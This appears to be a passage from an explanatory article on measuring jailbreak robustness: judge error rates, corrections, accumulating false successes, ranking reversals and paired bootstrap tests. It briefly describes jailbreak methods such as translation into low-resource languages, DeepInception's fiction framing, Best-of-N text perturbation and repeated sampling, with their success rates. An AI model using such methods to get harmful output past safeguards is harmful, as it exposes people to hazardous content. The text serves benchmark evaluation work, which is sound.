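*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with $h$ and $f$ estimated from human-labelled answers. In the example, the correction gives the right answer of 50% for both models if the tester uses each model's own error rates. If the tester uses the average rates for both ($h=83\%$, $f=23\%$), the corrected rates are 38% and 62%, and the false gap grows from 14 points to 23.

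Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in a test of knowledge. In one of the two main subjects, using the same correction for two models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. The bias grows as $h-f$ shrinks, so sharing a correction is most dangerous when the judge is poor. Fiedler advises checking whether the judge is equally good on both models before sharing a correction between them.

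Judges can be very inaccurate on jailbreaks. The judge chosen for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) missed 16.4% of hazardous answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. With those error rates, models with true failure rates of 10% and 20% would appear to fail about 42% and 47% of the time. The benchmark grades each model against a fixed reference so that shared errors partly cancel, but according to its documentation, the errors may vary between models and attacks.

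Even the wording of a judge's instructions can change which model looks safer. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote twelve versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use each version to grade the same answers to 400 requests. The measured failure rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. GLM-5 looked 7 points less safe than Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one version and 2 points safer with another.

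### False successes add up

A judge's false positives matter more as the number of attempts grows, because one is enough to count a request as broken. If the judge wrongly reports a success on a share $f$ of failed attempts, and these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in $N$ attempts is

$$1-(1-f)^N.$$

If a judge has a 1% false-positive rate, the chance that it counts at least one failed attempt as a success is about 10% after 10 failed attempts, 63% after 100 and almost 100% after 1,000. Keeping that chance below 5% at 1,000 attempts requires a false-positive rate of no more than about 1 in 20,000. Missed successes matter less at large budgets if the model gives several harmful answers, because the judge needs to recognise only one.

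Judge errors can make two models' curves cross. Suppose model G always answers the same 20% of harmful requests and refuses the rest, and the judge grades all its responses correctly. Model H refuses every request, but in a style that the judge mistakes for a harmful answer 1% of the time. Model H looks much safer with one attempt per request, but less safe with 23 or more.

The 63% figure is too high if the mistakes are not independent. A judge that always misclassifies refusals about one topic will flag the same requests repeatedly, and the repeated flags add little to the share of requests counted as broken. Testers therefore need to measure the judge's errors on whole sets of attempts as well as on single answers.

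*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) looked for this effect using 6,642 human labels of answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. On one small model, Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the text and tries many times, had the highest measured success rate of the attacks tested. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that were really harmful.

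That correction probably lowers Best-of-N's success rate too much. If 22% of flagged answers are harmful and a request has ten flagged answers, the chance that at least one is harmful is 92%, assuming independence. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers per request for this reason. Its finding that judges do little better than a coin flip is also narrower than it sounds, because it comes from answers that had already fooled or convinced another judge.

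### Eight attacks and three judges

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3, using 50 harmful requests and three judges. The first judge used keyword matching and counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second was a trained classifier. The third was a larger Qwen3 model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was.

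Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time according to keyword matching, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to the Qwen3 judge. It was the strongest of the eight attacks by the first two measures and the weakest by the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final answers from Vicuna and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

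A ranking also reversed when the number of attempts changed. An attack that has a model rewrite the request succeeded on 64% of requests to Vicuna, with up to 25 answers per request. DeepInception, which hides the request in a science-fiction story, succeeded on 32% with one answer per request. When both were allowed up to five answers, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and rewriting on 16%. The second comparison is fairer, but rewriting also went from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole change.

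In another experiment, Llama 2 received each unaltered request 100 times. On a single try, none of the requests had succeeded according to any of the judges. After 100 tries, the success rate was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the Qwen3 judge, while one person's informal reading put it at about 42%. Much of the rise measured by keyword matching was false, but the model did give some harmful answers that a single try would have missed.

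All three judges rank Llama 2 as the safest model and Vicuna as the least safe when results are averaged over the eight attacks, but single attacks can give a different order. Under PAIR, Qwen3 looks 26 points safer than Llama 2 according to the classifier (34% against 60%), while Llama 2 looks 12 points safer according to the Qwen3 judge (8% against 20%). The second gap is only six of the 50 requests, so it could be chance, and anyone who searches through eight attacks and three pairs of models is likely to find a few such reversals.

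### A ranking that depends on the judge

Changing the judge also reverses one of the comparisons from the tests of repeated jailbreak attempts. Feng and colleagues graded the answers with both HarmBench's classifier and GPT-4.1-mini, which followed written instructions. The table shows the share of 159 requests broken within 1,000 random text changes.

| Judge | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Looks safer |
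|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 92.62% | 97.55% | GPT-4.1-mini |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 88.59% | 87.99% | Llama-3.1-8B |

The first gap is about eight requests and the second about one, so the models are effectively tied under the second judge. Changing the judge lowered Llama's rate by 9.6 points and GPT-4.1-mini's by 4.0, which is the opposite of what one would expect if GPT-4.1-mini were lenient towards its own answers.

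Changing the judge mainly moves the point where the curves meet. In the fitted SABER curves, Llama looks about 10 points safer than GPT-4.1-mini at one attempt with either judge. With HarmBench's classifier, the curves cross at about 50 attempts, but with the other judge they are still level at 1,000. Under each of the other two attacks, the same model looks safer with either judge.

The models also had different answer limits, 300 tokens (short pieces of text, often part of a word) for Llama and 500 for GPT-4.1-mini. A longer answer has more room for harmful content, and the judges' error rates may change with length. A fair comparison would give both models the same limit and have people label a sample of the answers on which the judges disagree.

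### Testing a reversal

Even with a perfect judge, a new set of requests would give somewhat different rates. The best way to estimate this uncertainty is to compare the two models request by request. Suppose model A fails on 30 of 100 requests and model B fails on 20. The separate 95% intervals for the two rates, 21–39% and 12–28%, overlap widely. But if A also fails on 19 of the 20 requests that B fails on, then only A fails on 11 requests and only B fails on one. If the models were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The interval for the difference is about 3 to 17 points. As *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out, one error bar per model is not in general enough to compare models.

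For whole curves, testers can use the paired bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test data. If a model failed on $c_i$ of $m$ attempts at scenario $i$, the chance that $N$ of those attempts, picked at random, include a failure is

$$F_i(N)=1-\binom{m-c_i}{N}\bigg/\binom{m}{N}.$$

Averaging over the scenarios gives the safety curve up to $m$ attempts. The test then has three steps.

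1. Draw as many scenarios as the test contains, at random and with replacement, and keep both models' results for each scenario drawn.
2. Calculate the difference between the two curves at every budget of interest.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times, and use the middle 95% of the differences at each budget as the interval.

The data support a reversal if the interval for the difference between the two models' attack success rates lies entirely above zero at one budget and entirely below it at another. To compute that interval, testers should draw whole scenarios rather than single attempts, because attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. In Anthropic's July tests of computer use, for example, Opus 5's lead over Sonnet 5 looks decisive if testers treat every attempt as independent, but the successful attempts came from only a few scenarios.

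Testers who examine many budgets or summaries also need a stricter significance level. With nine independent comparisons and no real differences, there is a 37% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared ten models in 45 pairs and so required a level of 0.11%. The correction is stricter than necessary for summaries of one curve, because they tend to rise and fall together. A tester who names two budgets in advance needs no correction, provided that both differences are significant at the 5% level.

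Without the outcome of each request, Feng and colleagues' results with HarmBench's classifier allow only a rougher, unpaired interval for the difference between the two models. Llama looks safer by about 6 to 13 points at one attempt, and GPT-4.1-mini looks safer by between 0.2 and 9.7 points at 1,000 attempts. A tester who had chosen those two budgets in advance could narrowly claim that the ranking reverses. After a correction for the six summaries compared earlier, the interval at 1,000 attempts includes zero. Pairing the requests would probably narrow that interval, perhaps enough to exclude zero again.

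Resampling scenarios doesn't reveal a biased judge, because the same bias is in every sample. Fiedler therefore also resamples the human-labelled answers used to correct the judge, so the interval reflects uncertainty about the judge's error rates. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds a useful check by comparing two sets of answers from the same model. Anthropic's two nearly identical coding runs on Opus 5 were accidentally such a check, and they suggest a gap of five scenarios between two different models would mean little.

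### Conclusions that the conditions allow

Even when the conditions hold, the model that is safer at one budget can be less safe at another. It makes no sense to compare one model's success rate within one attempt with another's within 1,000, because these are different quantities. But a tester can compare both models at one attempt and again at 1,000, with the same requests, attack and judge. If the order changes, and the judge is about equally accurate on both models, the tester can conclude that one model is safer against attackers with one attempt and the other against attackers with 1,000. To call either model safer overall, the tester also has to say how common each kind of attacker is.

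If two judges score the same answers but rank two models in opposite orders, the reversal comes from the judges. They may use different definitions of harm, in which case the tester has to choose one. Or one judge may make more mistakes, and people can find out which by labelling a sample of the answers.

Some conclusions don't require comparing attack success rates. For example, one confirmed harmful answer shows that a model can give such answers, and Chouldechova and colleagues accept testing for that purpose.

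Few testers could meet the conditions in full, because nobody knows exactly which harmful requests attackers will make, but ranking two models often doesn't require meeting them all. If one model fails less often in every category of request, it is safer whatever mix of those categories attackers choose, provided that the mix is the same for both models. The judge's errors also matter less when they are small compared with the gap between the models' failure rates. In Zhang's tests, DeepSeek V3 had the highest failure rate of the six models under all twelve versions of the judge's instructions, always by at least 5 points. A buyer could reasonably conclude that DeepSeek V3 was the least safe of the six on those requests, even while putting little trust in any one of its twelve failure rates.
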